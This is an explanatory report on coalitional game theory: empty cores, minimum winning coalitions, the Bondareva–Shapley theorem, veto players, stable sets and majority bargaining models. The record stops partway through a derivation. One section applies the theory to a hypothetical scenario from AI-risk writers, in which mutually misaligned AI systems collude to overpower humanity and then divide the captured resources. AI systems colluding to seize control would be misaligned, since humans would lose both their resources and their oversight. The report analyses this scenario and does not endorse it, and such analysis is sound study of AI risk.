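# Empty cores and minimum winning coalitions in games of dividing captured resources

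## What is a game of dividing captured resources?

A game of dividing captured resources is a model of a conflict in which any strong enough group of players can seize a prize and share it as its members like. It belongs to cooperative game theory, the branch of game theory that studies what groups of players can obtain by acting together. The model applies both to a legislature that divides a budget by majority vote and to allied states that divide the land of a defeated enemy.

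Such games usually have an empty core, which means that whatever division the players reach, some group could impose another that all its members prefer. The winners also have a reason to exclude partners they do not need, since each one would take a share of a fixed prize. The political scientist William Riker built a theory of minimum winning coalitions on this point. Both ideas may apply to a hypothetical case that some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have described, in which several AI systems overpower humanity and must then divide what they took.

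### Players, coalitions and what they can take

In one game of dividing captured resources, players 1, 2 and 3 compete for a prize of size 1. Any two of them together can take the whole prize, whatever the third does, but no player can take anything alone.

A coalition is any group of players who act together. Kalai (2007), in a survey of coalitional games, counts every nonempty subset of the players as a coalition, including a single player and the set of all players, called the grand coalition. With n players there are 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, which is seven in the example and more than a million with twenty players.

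The basic tool is the characteristic function, v. As Narahari (2012), in *Coalitional Games*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, defines it, v assigns to each coalition S a number v(S), the total that its members could earn without any help from the players outside. The empty set has a worth of 0. In the three-player example:

- v({1}) = v({2}) = v({3}) = 0
- v({1, 2}) = v({1, 3}) = v({2, 3}) = 1
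- v({1, 2, 3}) = 1

The description of the game contains nothing else, such as weapons, an order of moves, or a record of who spoke to whom. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a paper that compares game theory with reinforcement learning, points out that cooperative game theory leaves out actions and treats v(S) as a binding agreement about what the coalition can guarantee.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory in the 1940s, proposed to calculate v(S), the total that S can guarantee itself, by assuming that all the players outside S join forces to minimize that total and that S then makes its best reply. This assumption seems too pessimistic for ordinary business partners, because outsiders mostly care about their own profits and would not go out of their way to ruin someone else's. Narahari defends it on the grounds that outsiders might still commit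 to such a threat to get better terms. The assumption hardly needs defending in a fight over a fixed prize, because whatever one side takes, the other loses.

A single number per coalition is enough only if shares are transferable. Narahari states this as an assumption about money, a commodity that players can freely give each other and that raises the recipient's payoff by one unit for each unit received. A coalition worth 1 can then split that 1 in any way. Without transferable shares, v(S) would have to be a set of possible payoff lists for each coalition S, which would make the analysis much harder.

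When every coalition can take either the whole prize or none of it, as in the example, each coalition is either winning or losing. A winning coalition can take the whole prize whatever the others do. The three pairs and the grand coalition are winning. Each pair is also a minimal winning coalition, because it would lose if either member left, but the grand coalition is not, because it would still win if any one member left.

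The players need not be equally strong, but their strength matters only because it determines which coalitions win. Narahari borrows an example of a parliament in which four parties hold 45, 25, 15 and 12 seats and a bill needs 51 votes. The largest party can win with any one partner, and the three smaller parties can win together with 52 seats. The party with 12 seats can therefore do whatever the party with 25 can do. Either one can give the largest party enough votes, and the three smaller parties cannot win without both. If seats stand for military strength, the same winning coalitions describe a seizure of resources by four unequal powers.

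### Dividing a dollar by unanimity and by majority

The textbook form of the problem is a game called divide-the-dollar. Each of three players proposes a way to split the prize, and a rule determines whose proposals must match for a split to take effect. If the required proposals don't match, everyone gets nothing. Narahari, who follows a textbook by the economist Roger Myerson, sets out four versions with a prize of 300, which this report rescales to 1.

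| Version | Whose proposals must match | Winning coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All three players | {1, 2, 3} |
| Fixed pair | Players 1 and 2 | {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} |
| Indispensable player | Player 1 and either of the others | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} |
| Majority | Any two players | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} |

The majority version is the three-player example above.

The four versions show why a theory of bargaining has to account for coalitions. The mathematician John Nash had proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the players' gains over what each would get if talks failed. Applied to three players, this rule gives each a third in all four versions, because the possible divisions and the fallback of zero are always the same. An equal split is sensible under unanimity but much less so in the fixed-pair version, where players 1 and 2 could take half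 each without player 3.

Narahari points out that equal thirds can still hold if the players must submit their proposals simultaneously. If players 1 and 2 each expect the other to propose thirds, neither gains by proposing anything else. The equal split fails under an assumption that Myerson called effective negotiation, under which the members of a coalition agree to and carry out any change of plan that they see would benefit all of them, unless it would break an agreement that some of them have made with outsiders. Players 1 and 2 both do better with halves than with thirds, so they switch. Much of the theory that follows rests on this assumption, which is strong because it requires every group to be able to meet, reach a bargain and act on it.

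In the version with a veto player, nobody can win without player 1. One would expect player 1 to get more than either of the other two, but how much more is unclear. Narahari lists possible divisions ranging from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (1, 0, 0).

Seizure resembles the majority version because the winners do not need the losers' consent. If players 1 and 2 can take the prize from player 3 by force, player 3's refusal to agree does not shrink the prize or slow the other two down. A joint venture among three firms, each of which owns a patent that the product requires, is an example of the unanimity version. Even the smallest firm can insist on a share, because the others cannot make the product without its patent.

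The resemblance to voting is imperfect. Everyone in a parliament can count the seats, while states often go to war because they disagree about who would win. A characteristic function cannot represent that disagreement, because each coalition either can take the prize or cannot, and all the players know which.

### What it means to overturn a division

An allocation is a list of shares, one for each player, that add up to the whole prize. In the example, it is (x₁, x₂, x₃) with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. No share is negative, because any player could get 0 by staying out of every deal.

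A coalition S can overturn an allocation if it can take enough for itself to make all its members better off. It can do this if the total its members receive under the allocation is less than v(S). Narahari's *The Core* (2012) uses "can improve on" instead of "can overturn", and MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *Cooperative Games* use "blocks".

Comparing totals is sufficient because shares are transferable. Suppose players 1 and 2 have agreed on (1/2, 1/2, 0). Players 2 and 3 now hold 1/2 between them, but v({2, 3}) = 1, so they could have 1/2 more. If they split that surplus evenly, each gains 1/4 and the result is (0, 3/4, 1/4). Player 1 loses everything and cannot stop them. The same method works for any coalition whose members hold less than its worth, with each member receiving the old share plus an equal part of the difference.

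Equal shares of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) can also be overturned, because any pair holds 2/3 in total and could take 1 instead. The core is the set of allocations that no coalition can overturn, and in the majority version it is empty. Under unanimity, equal shares are in the core, because no pair can take anything on its own and any change made by all three would leave at least one of them with less.

### When a conflict fits the model

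A real or imagined conflict is a game of this kind only if several things are true of it.

1. The prize is fixed. The winners get the same total whoever they are and however many they are, and the fighting destroys none of it. Many cooperative ventures are different. In a game about communication satellites that Narahari reproduces, players 1 and 2 earn 8 together and all three earn 11.2, so the pair has good reason to bring in the third. In the majority game a third partner adds nothing to what a winning pair can take and still wants a share.

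2. There are at least three separate players. Suppose there are only two and neither can win alone. Then nothing can happen without both of them, and neither can overturn what they have agreed. The MIT notes treat the slightly more general case in which the players could get p and q on their own: every split of the dollar that gives them at least those amounts is safe. "Separate" refers to what the players want. Two players with the same aim are in effect one, and in the three-player example such a pair would win every time.

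3. No player is strong enough to win alone. If player 1 could take the prize single-handed, v({1}) would be 1 and player 1 would have no reason to bargain with anyone.

4. The players can divide the prize finely and pass shares to one another. Money comes close to this, and land and computing power come fairly close. A throne does not, unless whoever sits on it can pay the supporters in something else.

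5. Every player always wants more, and cares only about the size of his or her own share. Player 3 lured player 2 away from the even split by offering 3/4 instead of 1/2. If player 2 had no use for anything beyond 1/2, or felt loyal to player 1, the offer would have failed. It does not matter if the extra quarter is worth less to player 2 than the first half was, so long as it is worth something.

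If the third condition fails, one player takes everything. If the fifth fails for even one player, a division that seems vulnerable may hold, because the players needed to overturn it do not want to.

### The AI scenario

The scenario in which a group of AI systems overpowers humanity is hypothetical. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay from an online forum, begins with a world of many AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems able to do most of the intellectual work that people do). They are about equally capable, because no laboratory has a clear lead, and their goals conflict with humanity's and with one another's. The essay describes them as powerful, mutually hostile parties facing weaker ones who hold the resources they want. It compares them to colonizers from rival nations who fought each other for generations and still cooperated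 in enslaving native peoples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose list of arguments about AI risk, *AGI Ruin*, is on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, considers twenty superintelligences (systems far more capable than any human) with twenty different sets of goals. He thinks they would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. In his illustration, an AI that wants only staples wins the help of one that wants only paperclips by committing to share half the universe with it.

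The AI systems would then have to divide what they had taken. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, two AIs agree that "This is mine, and that is yours", and set nothing aside for humans who could not put up much of a fight. The forum essay adds that the AIs have no interest in more signatories, since each one is another party to divide with. A participant in another online exchange, *Why do they collude with each other rather than with some human group?*, expects the AIs to try to ensure that they all keep some bargaining power after the takeover, because promises alone would be a poor guarantee. It is unclear whether such systems would satisfy the five conditions, and the second is already in doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a "hard call" whether there would be several comparable AIs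 or a single dominant one, and they suggest that several might merge or build one successor to represent their combined goals. If that successor pursued a weighted sum of those goals, as the forum essay imagines, the AIs would have to bargain over the weights before they built it.

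## Why can every majority division be overturned?

An allocation belongs to the core, the set that no coalition can overturn, if it meets two requirements (N is the grand coalition):

- the shares of all the players add up to v(N), the whole prize
- for every coalition S, the shares of its members add up to at least v(S)

In the three-player majority game any pair can take the whole prize of 1, so the second requirement gives three inequalities:

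- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1
- x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1
- x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1

Each player's share appears in two of the three inequalities. Adding them gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3, so the shares must total at least 3/2. The players have only 1 to divide, so the core is empty.

In *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, Ray does this calculation for any game in which each pair can get a and all three players together can get b. The core is empty unless b is at least 3a/2, meaning that each pair can get at most two-thirds of what all three can get.

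A game can fail this test even when the third player contributes something. *Cooperative Games: Definition and the Core* (Strass, 2026) describes three hospitals that each need an X-ray machine. A $5 million machine can serve one or two hospitals, and a $9 million machine can serve all three. Two hospitals that share a machine save $5 million together, and three save $6 million. The third hospital adds $1 million, but the core is still empty because giving every pair at least the $5 million it could save on its own would take $7.5 million.

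A second argument shows that the majority game has an empty core. Since the shares add up to 1, at least one player must have a positive share. The other two then hold less than 1 between them, but they form a majority, so they can gain by taking the full 1 for themselves. This argument works for any majority game with three or more players, because all the players except one still form a majority.

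### A cycle of offers

In *The Logic of Contracts*, Schulte gives the first two steps of a sequence in which each new division overturns the previous one. The table continues the sequence until it repeats.

| Step | Division | Who imposes it | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | | |
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Players 1 and 2 | Each goes from 1/3 to 1/2 |
| 2 | (2/3, 0, 1/3) | Players 1 and 3 | Player 1 goes from 1/2 to 2/3, player 3 from 0 to 1/3 |
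| 3 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | Players 2 and 3 | Player 2 goes from 0 to 1/3, player 3 from 1/3 to 2/3 |
| 4 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | Players 1 and 2 | Player 1 goes from 0 to 1/3, player 2 from 1/3 to 2/3 |
| 5 | (2/3, 0, 1/3) | Players 1 and 3 | Player 1 goes from 1/3 to 2/3, player 3 from 0 to 1/3 |

Step 5 repeats the division of step 2. From then on, the excluded player always approaches the winner who has 1/3, offers 2/3 and keeps the remaining 1/3. In each cycle, every player gets 2/3, 1/3 and 0 once, for an average of 1/3, the same share everyone had at the start. The players would lose nothing on average by returning to equal shares and staying there, but any two could gain immediately by splitting the third player's share.

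Schulte predicts that when the core is empty, negotiations will cycle endlessly. The proof shows only that for every division some coalition could do better, and its members might still choose not to act. Narahari, again following Myerson, gives two reasons why they might not. They may have signed an agreement that none of them can leave without the consent of the rest. Without such an agreement, they may fear that later negotiations will leave them worse off. Player 1 has good reason for that fear at step 2, because giving up 1/2 for 2/3 leads to 0 one step later.

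Ray similarly objects that the definition of the core ignores what happens after a coalition has moved. One repair is to count a coalition's move only if its new agreement is safe from smaller groups inside it, but Ray proves that this leaves the core unchanged. The repair is too weak for the majority game because, once players 1 and 3 have taken the prize, neither could do better alone, and the threat comes from player 2, who is outside the coalition. Allowing for outsiders requires a different concept, such as the stable sets of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

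### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Adding up the three pairs showed that the majority game's core is empty. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem extends this method into a test for an empty core in any game with transferable shares. Mizutani, Lee and Nishino (1994) credit the result to Olga Bondareva, who found it in 1962, and to Lloyd Shapley, who then derived a less demanding version of the condition in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

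The test uses weights. Give each coalition S a weight λ(S) between 0 and 1, in such a way that for every player the weights of all the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Weights of this kind are called balanced. Now multiply each coalition's worth by its weight and add up the results. The core is non-empty if and only if this total never exceeds the worth of the grand coalition, whichever balanced weights one picks. In symbols, the core is non-empty if and only if

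Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every λ such that, for each player i, the weights λ(S) of the coalitions containing i sum to 1.

If each pair in the majority game gets a weight of 1/2 and every other coalition gets 0, each player's weights add up to 1, because each player belongs to two pairs. The weighted total of the coalitions' values is then 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2, which is more than the grand coalition's value of 1.

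The weights are like parts of a working day. Every player has one day to spend, and a coalition that is active for half a day earns half its worth. If each pair works together for half a day, every player's day is full and the pairs earn 3/2 in all, which is more than the grand coalition can earn. This total measures how much the pairs could demand, not how much they could actually seize, since there is only one prize. No division of the prize can meet all of these demands.

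Half of the theorem has a short proof. If x is in the core, then for every coalition S the members' shares add up to at least v(S). We multiply each of these inequalities by λ(S) and add them up. Each player's share then has a total weight of exactly 1, so the weighted shares add up to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, which is v(N). The weighted total of the worths therefore cannot exceed v(N). If it does for some set of balanced weights, the core is empty.

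The other half is harder, because one has to show that a suitable division exists whenever no such weights can be found. Bondareva used linear programming, the mathematics of making a sum as small or as large as possible subject to linear inequalities. The proof, which Narahari also follows, goes like this:

1. Ask for the smallest total x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ that would give every coalition S at least v(S). This is a linear program. Its answer is at least v(N), because the grand coalition is one of the coalitions. If the answer is exactly v(N), the prize is large enough and the core is non-empty. If the answer is larger, the core is empty.

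2. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with one variable for each inequality in the original. Here the variables are the weights λ(S). The dual asks for the largest value of Σ λ(S)v(S) that balanced weights can give.

3. By a standard theorem called strong duality, the two programs have the same answer. The smallest prize that would satisfy everyone is therefore equal to the largest weighted total, and the core is non-empty exactly when that total is no more than v(N).

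For the three-player majority game, the first program gives each player 1/2, for a total of 3/2. The second gives each pair a weight of 1/2, and its total is also 3/2. The players have only 1 to divide, so they are short by 1/2.

There are infinitely many ways to choose balanced weights, but Ray explains that a finite number of checks is enough. With three players, and provided that separate coalitions never lose by merging, the only check needed puts a weight of 1/2 on each pair. The core is then non-empty if v({1, 2}) + v({1, 3}) + v({2, 3}) is no more than twice v({1, 2, 3}). In an example from Narahari, the pairs are worth 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and all three players together are worth 1. The pairs add up to 1.5, which is less than 2, so the core is non-empty and includes the division (0.25, 0.5, 0.25).

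### Veto players

When every coalition either takes the whole prize or gets nothing, the core is non-empty if and only if there is at least one veto player, a player who belongs to every winning coalition. If there are veto players, the core consists of all the divisions that give them everything. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, call this a folklore result, meaning that it is well known but has no clear author.

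The lecture notes *A Special Class of TU games* contain a short proof that the core is empty when no player has a veto. If a player has no veto, the others can win without that player, so in any core allocation they must already hold the whole prize, and that player gets 0. If nobody has a veto, everyone must get 0, which contradicts the requirement that the shares add up to 1. If there are veto players and they hold the whole prize, no coalition can overturn the division, because every winning coalition includes all of them and so already has everything it could take.

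The four versions of divide-the-dollar come out as follows.

| Version | Veto players | Core |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1, 2 and 3 | Every division |
| Fixed pair | 1 and 2 | Every division between players 1 and 2 |
| Indispensable player | 1 | (1, 0, 0) only |
| Majority | None | Empty |

The third line holds even though player 1 cannot win alone, because player 1 needs only one helper and has two to choose from. Suppose that players 1 and 2 agree on (0.6, 0.4, 0). Player 3 can offer to join player 1 for 0.2, which gives (0.8, 0, 0.2). Player 2 can then offer to join for 0.1, and so on until the helper's share is close to nothing. In the majority game, players 2 and 3 could stop this by joining forces against player 1, but here they cannot win together.

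Players 2 and 3 could resist by agreeing that neither will join player 1 without the other. Player 1 would then have to bargain with them as if they were a single player, and might have to give up a large share. The core does not account for such a pact because players 2 and 3 cannot seize anything without player 1. Narahari notes more generally that when agreements are binding, some kinds of bargaining may prevent even a core allocation from being reached.

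The veto-player theorem also explains why every split is safe between two players who can win only together, since each has a veto. The Bondareva–Shapley test gives the same answer, because the pair is the only coalition worth anything and its weight cannot exceed 1. However, the core does not determine how they will divide the prize, since it includes both an even split and one that gives a single player 99 per cent.

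When each player has a weight and a coalition needs a certain total to win, even the strongest player has a veto only if all the others together fall short of that total. *A Special Class of TU games* gives an example with weights of 7, 4, 3, 3 and 1 in which a coalition needs 10. The players with 4, 3 and 3 can win without the player with 7, so no player has a veto and the core is empty. In another example, the weights are 49, 49 and 2 and a coalition needs 51. Any two players can win, so this is the three-player majority game again.

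Raising the number of votes needed to win can give parties a veto. In the four-party parliament described earlier, the two largest parties have 45 and 25 seats. No party has a veto when 51 votes are needed, but when 80 are needed, every winning coalition includes the two largest parties, and any division between them is in the core. In *The Core*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham make the same change to a parliament dividing $100 million and get the same result. The two smaller parties receive nothing. The large parties need the votes of one of them, but either is enough, so neither can hold out for a share.

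### How losses restore stability

So far, a coalition that overturns a division has received the whole prize. Suppose instead that overturning the division destroys a fraction c of the prize, perhaps through fighting or sabotage. The winners then have only 1 − c to share.

Let n equally strong players each hold 1/n, and let any q of them be enough to win. A coalition of q players holds q/n and could take 1 − c. It has nothing to gain if q/n ≥ 1 − c, which is the same as

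c ≥ 1 − q/n

A larger coalition already holds more and could take at most 1 − c, so it has nothing to gain either. Therefore, once c reaches 1 − q/n, no coalition can gain by overturning equal shares.

Below that level, any division can be overturned. The q players with the smallest shares hold at most q/n between them, because their average share cannot be higher than the average for everyone. If q/n is less than 1 − c, those players can do better by acting together. This follows from a more general result that Ray proves for games in which only the size of a coalition matters. Such a game has a nonempty core if and only if no coalition could get more per member than the grand coalition does.

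| Players (n) | Needed to win (q) | Loss that makes equal shares safe (1 − q/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2/5 |
| 9 | 5 | 4/9 |
| 101 | 51 | 50/101, or about 0.495 |
| 9 | 6 | 1/3 |

In a majority game q is more than half of n, so the threshold is less than 1/2. In the last line, six of the nine players must act together, as they might have to if attackers needed twice the strength of defenders. Better defences lower the loss needed to keep the peace.

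With three players, a division is in the core if and only if nobody has more than c. Any pair holds whatever the third player does not, so it has no reason to move if the third player's share is no more than c. When c is 1/3, only the equal division is in the core. When c is 0.4, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is in the core too. The division (1/2, 1/2, 0), which leaves one player out, is in the core only when c is at least 1/2. Moderate losses thus protect fairly equal divisions but not a pair that takes everything.

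The threshold depends on the loss being the same whoever fights, but the loss may well be smaller when a large coalition attacks a small one. Suppose that five players hold 1/5 each, that three of them would destroy half the prize in defeating the other two, and that four would destroy only a tenth of it in defeating one. Three players have no reason to attack, because they hold 0.6 and would end up with 0.5. But four players hold 0.8 and would end up with 0.9, so they have a reason to attack the fifth. With n players holding equal shares, each is protected from all the others only if such an attack would destroy at least 1/n of the prize.

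It also matters that the players are equally strong. In the parliament where 51 votes are needed, suppose each of the four parties holds 1/4 of the resources. The largest party and any one partner can win and together hold 1/2, so the loss c would have to be at least 1/2 to stop them. If the largest party instead holds 2/5 and each of the others holds 1/5, every minimal winning coalition holds 3/5, whether it is the largest party with one partner or the three smaller parties together. A smaller loss of 2/5 is then enough to protect the division.

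The Bondareva–Shapley theorem confirms that no division of this prize is stable if the loss c is less than 2/5. A weight of 1/3 on each pair that includes the largest party and 2/3 on the coalition of the three smaller parties gives a balanced set of weights that add up to 5/3. If each of these coalitions could get 1 − c, a nonempty core would require (5/3)(1 − c) ≤ 1, so c must be at least 2/5.

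#### Fines and subsidies

A fine on any coalition that leaves has the same effect as a loss. The least core is the set of allocations that no coalition would gain by leaving, given the smallest fine for which such allocations exist. *Least cores in energy community games* (2025) credits the idea to Maschler and colleagues in 1979 and regards these allocations as the most stable. In the three-player majority game, the smallest fine is 1/3 and the only allocation in the least core is equal thirds. In Narahari's version, each member of the coalition pays separately, so each player in a pair would have to pay 1/6, for the same total of 1/3.

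Bachrach and colleagues look at the opposite remedy, in which an outsider pays the players to stay together. They define the cost of stability as the smallest payment that gives the game a core. With n equally strong players, q of whom are needed to win, it is (n/q − 1) times the prize. In the three-player game, the outsider must add 1/2 so that each player gets 1/2 and every pair already has the 1 that it could take. For the three hospitals, Strass calculates a subsidy of $1.5 million, the difference between the $6 million they save and the $7.5 million needed to satisfy every pair.

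The subsidy is larger than the fine because it has to raise what everyone holds, while the fine only has to lower what a departing coalition can get. For equally strong players, both work by making the total the players share by staying together n/q times what a winning coalition could take by leaving.

The losers of a fight may partly determine how much of the prize is destroyed. If player 3 could destroy a third of it when players 1 and 2 attacked, equal shares would be safe, provided that players 1 and 2 believed player 3 would do it. The threat would have to deter the attack, because destroying part of the prize afterwards would not get player 3 a share of it.

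## If no division is stable, does the bargaining ever end?

When the core is empty, some coalition can always gain by replacing the agreed division with a new one, which economists call recontracting. This doesn't mean players will keep doing so. In *Why so much stability?*, Shepsle and Weingast (2012) similarly distinguish preference cycles from voting cycles in legislatures. In a preference cycle, one majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and another prefers A to C. This becomes a voting cycle only if the members actually vote for B, then C, then A again.

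The majority game has many preference cycles. Whether the players follow them depends on facts that the characteristic function leaves out, such as who may make an offer, whether an accepted offer is final, and how far ahead the players look.

### McKelvey's theorem and Tullock's question

The best argument for expecting disorder comes from the political scientist Richard McKelvey, who studied majority votes on policies that differ in more than one respect, such as a tax rate and a level of military spending. In 1976 he proved that all possible policies belong to the same cycle unless one is an equilibrium, meaning that no majority prefers another policy to it. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, a short guide to the theorem, adds that without an equilibrium, a majority always prefers some other policy to the one in force.

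McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. McKelvey assumes only that voters' preferences are continuous and that no two voters have the same preferences over any small region. Someone who controls the agenda, the order in which proposals come to a vote, can therefore reach almost any outcome through majority votes, even one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

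The three-player game has chains like this too. In the table below, each new division beats the one before it by two votes to one. Divisions may waste part of the prize.

| Vote | New division | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | |
| 1 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | Players 2 and 3 |
| 2 | (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | Players 1 and 3 |
| 3 | (0.02, 0.02, 0) | Players 1 and 2 |

After three votes, 96 per cent of the prize is gone and all three players are worse off than at the start.

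Players who looked ahead would not vote this way. Player 3 accepts 0.98 in the second vote without considering that players 1 and 2 will then hold so little that they will vote for almost anything. According to Kalandrakis's *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* (2007), McKelvey acknowledged that such short-sighted voting was unrealistic. Kalandrakis calls the theorem "suggestive but not conclusive" about the stability of majority decisions, because it leaves open whether the players have strategies that are best replies to one another.

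In a 1981 essay quoted in LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should* (2011), the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so much stability. Real legislatures pass acts fairly quickly and then leave them unchanged for long periods, which is hard to reconcile with endless cycling. Grofman and Uhlaner also note that cycles should be common in theory, yet researchers almost never observe them.

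Tullock later argued in *Why no cycles* (2000) that legislators negotiate most acts in private and arrive at bills that no ordinary alternative could beat. His argument is less convincing for a fixed prize, because every division loses to some alternative. Private talks would help only if the members also promised to vote against such alternatives and kept their promises.

Feld, Grofman and Miller found that someone who controls the agenda in votes on policies can move the outcome towards the centre of the range much more easily than away from it. This limit seems weaker when the vote is on how to divide a fixed prize, since three votes were enough to get from equal thirds to near-total waste.

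According to LegBranch, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle gave the most influential answer to Tullock. He argued that institutions such as committees and rules of procedure keep most of the proposals that could win a majority from reaching a vote. However, a majority that dislikes the results can often change the rules, and victors dividing captured resources may have no such rules.

### Stable sets

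Von Neumann and Morgenstern had looked for stability in a set of allocations instead of a single one. Grabisch and Sudhölter (2020), in *Characterization of TU games with stable cores by nested balancedness*, define a stable set by two conditions:

- Internal stability: no allocation in the set overturns another allocation in the set.
- External stability: for every allocation outside the set, some allocation in the set overturns it.

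In the three-player majority game, the three even splits between two players form a stable set:

(1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2)

Internal stability requires that no division in the set overturn another. Moving from (1/2, 1/2, 0) to (1/2, 0, 1/2) leaves player 1 with the same amount and benefits only player 3, who cannot impose the change alone. The same reasoning applies in reverse and to any other pair in the set.

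External stability holds because in any division other than the three even splits, at least two players have less than 1/2, and both can gain by splitting the prize evenly between them. If two players had 1/2 each, the division would be one of the three even splits.

Players can still overturn an even split in the set. If players 1 and 2 have agreed on (1/2, 1/2, 0), player 3 can offer player 2 a better deal, such as (0, 3/4, 1/4). But that division is outside the set, and players 1 and 3 can overturn it with (1/2, 0, 1/2). Player 2 would then get nothing, so the offer is not attractive if player 2 expects this.

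#### Sets that discriminate against one player

The same game has infinitely many other stable sets. In each, one player receives a fixed share c, which is at least 0 but less than 1/2, and the other two divide the rest in any way. If player 3 has the fixed share, the set consists of all divisions (x₁, x₂, c) in which x₁ + x₂ = 1 − c.

No division in the set overturns another, because player 3 gets the same share in all of them and any gain for player 1 is a loss for player 2.

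1. If player 3 has more than c, players 1 and 2 have less than 1 − c between them. They can cut player 3 back to c and share the difference.

2. If player 3 has less than c, player 3 needs a partner who would gain from receiving 1 − c. At least one of the others has less than that, because if both had 1 − c or more, their total would be at least 2(1 − c), which is more than 1 when c is below 1/2.

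The second step fails if c is 1/2. The division (1/2, 1/2, 0) would then be outside the set, but player 3 couldn't offer either of the others more than the 1/2 they already have.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as a standard of behaviour, roughly a custom the players accept. Under the custom of even splits, any two players may form a pair but must share equally. Under a discriminatory custom, two players bargain freely while the third gets a fixed amount, which could be nothing. The excluded player is just as strong as the others, so the exclusion comes entirely from what the players expect of one another.

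Stable sets therefore explain how bargaining could stop, but not where. Every division of the prize belongs to at least one stable set, because some player always has less than 1/2 and we can take that player's share as the fixed one. Some other games have no stable set at all, according to a 1968 result by Lucas that Grabisch and Sudhölter cite. They also note that no algorithm for finding stable sets is known, and say that the core became more widely used mainly for these reasons.

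#### Looking further ahead

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1970s that players should judge a change by where it will eventually lead, not just by the next division. A player who does this might refuse some tempting offers and accept others only as steps towards something better.

Suppose that under a discriminatory custom player 3 gets nothing, and players 1 and 2 have agreed on (0.5, 0.5, 0). Player 1 then leaves to form a coalition with player 3 on (0.7, 0, 0.3). Player 2 wins player 1 back by offering (0.8, 0.2, 0), which again conforms to the custom, so player 1 has used player 3 to raise its own share from 0.5 to 0.8.

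A farsighted player 3 would have no reason to take part, because the episode ends with player 3 still at 0. The same reasoning applies to every stable set in this game. Suppose a pair starts at one division in the set and begins a series of changes that ends at another, which both members prefer. Since any pair can win, they could have imposed the final division directly. One division in the set would then overturn another, which would violate internal stability.

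The argument assumes that only the final division counts. If player 3 can spend the 0.3 before player 2 reacts, even a temporary share is worth having. It then matters how patient the players are and how long each division lasts.

### Objections and counter-objections

The bargaining set is another way of allowing for replies. Suppose some players have formed a coalition and agreed on shares. One member can object to another by naming a new coalition that excludes the other member and makes everyone in it better off. The other member can counter by naming a coalition that excludes the objector. This coalition must give its members at least what they have now, and must give anyone the objector tried to recruit at least what the objector offered. A division is in the bargaining set if every objection has a counter.

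Suppose players 1 and 2 have formed a pair and agreed on (0.6, 0.4, 0). Player 2 objects by offering player 3 the division (0, 0.5, 0.5). To counter, player 1 would have to match player 3's 0.5 and keep 0.6, which is more than the whole prize, so the objection stands.

If the pair had agreed on (0.5, 0.5, 0), player 2 would have to keep more than 0.5 to gain, which would leave less than 0.5 to offer player 3. Player 1 could match that offer and still keep 0.5. The even split is therefore the only division between the two that survives every objection.

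If all three players have agreed to share, the same test selects equal thirds. A player who tries to form a pair must keep more than 1/3, and so must offer the new partner less than 2/3. The player left out can match that offer and still keep more than 1/3.

Morelli (1997), in *Stable Demands and Bargaining Power in Majority Games*, observes that the bargaining set is never empty but is often too large. It contains a division for every way the players might group themselves, including unreasonable ones. For example, it includes an equal split among three players, even though any two of them could take the whole prize and do better.

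In Morelli's alternative, each player names a demand, the share they want for joining any winning coalition. Counter-objections must use the original demands. With three equally strong players, each demands 1/2, two of them form a coalition and receive their demands, and the third gets nothing. A player who asks for more risks being passed over for one who still demands 1/2.

When the players have different weights, Morelli finds that each winner's share is proportional to its bargaining power, which depends on the coalitions it can help to win. In the parliament with parties of 45, 25, 15 and 12 seats, where 51 votes are needed, the winning coalitions are the same as if the parties had 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes and needed 3, so the party with 12 seats can expect as much as the party with 25. The largest party would get 2/3 and its partner 1/3, or the three smaller parties would get 1/3 each.

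These concepts identify outcomes where the bargaining might stop. To find out whether it does, one has to specify who moves when and what happens after an agreement.

### When a vote ends the game

The best-known model of this kind comes from the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn, who published it in 1989. An odd number n of players divide a prize of 1 as follows:

1. A random draw, with equal chances for everyone, determines who proposes a division.
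2. The players vote on it without amendments. If a majority accepts, they receive their shares and the game ends.
3. If the proposal fails, a new round begins with another random draw.

A share received one round later is worth only δ times as much as the same share now, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Patient players have a δ close to 1.

Squintani notes in *Models of Elections* that the model has only one symmetric stationary equilibrium. "Stationary" means that players do the same thing whenever they face the same situation, whatever happened earlier. "Symmetric" means that equally placed players behave alike. Finding this equilibrium takes four steps.

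1. Suppose that the first proposal always passes. The players are alike before the draw and will share a prize of 1, so each expects 1/n on average.

2. A player who helps to defeat a proposal can look forward to a new round, which is worth δ/n. The player therefore accepts any offer of at least δ/n.

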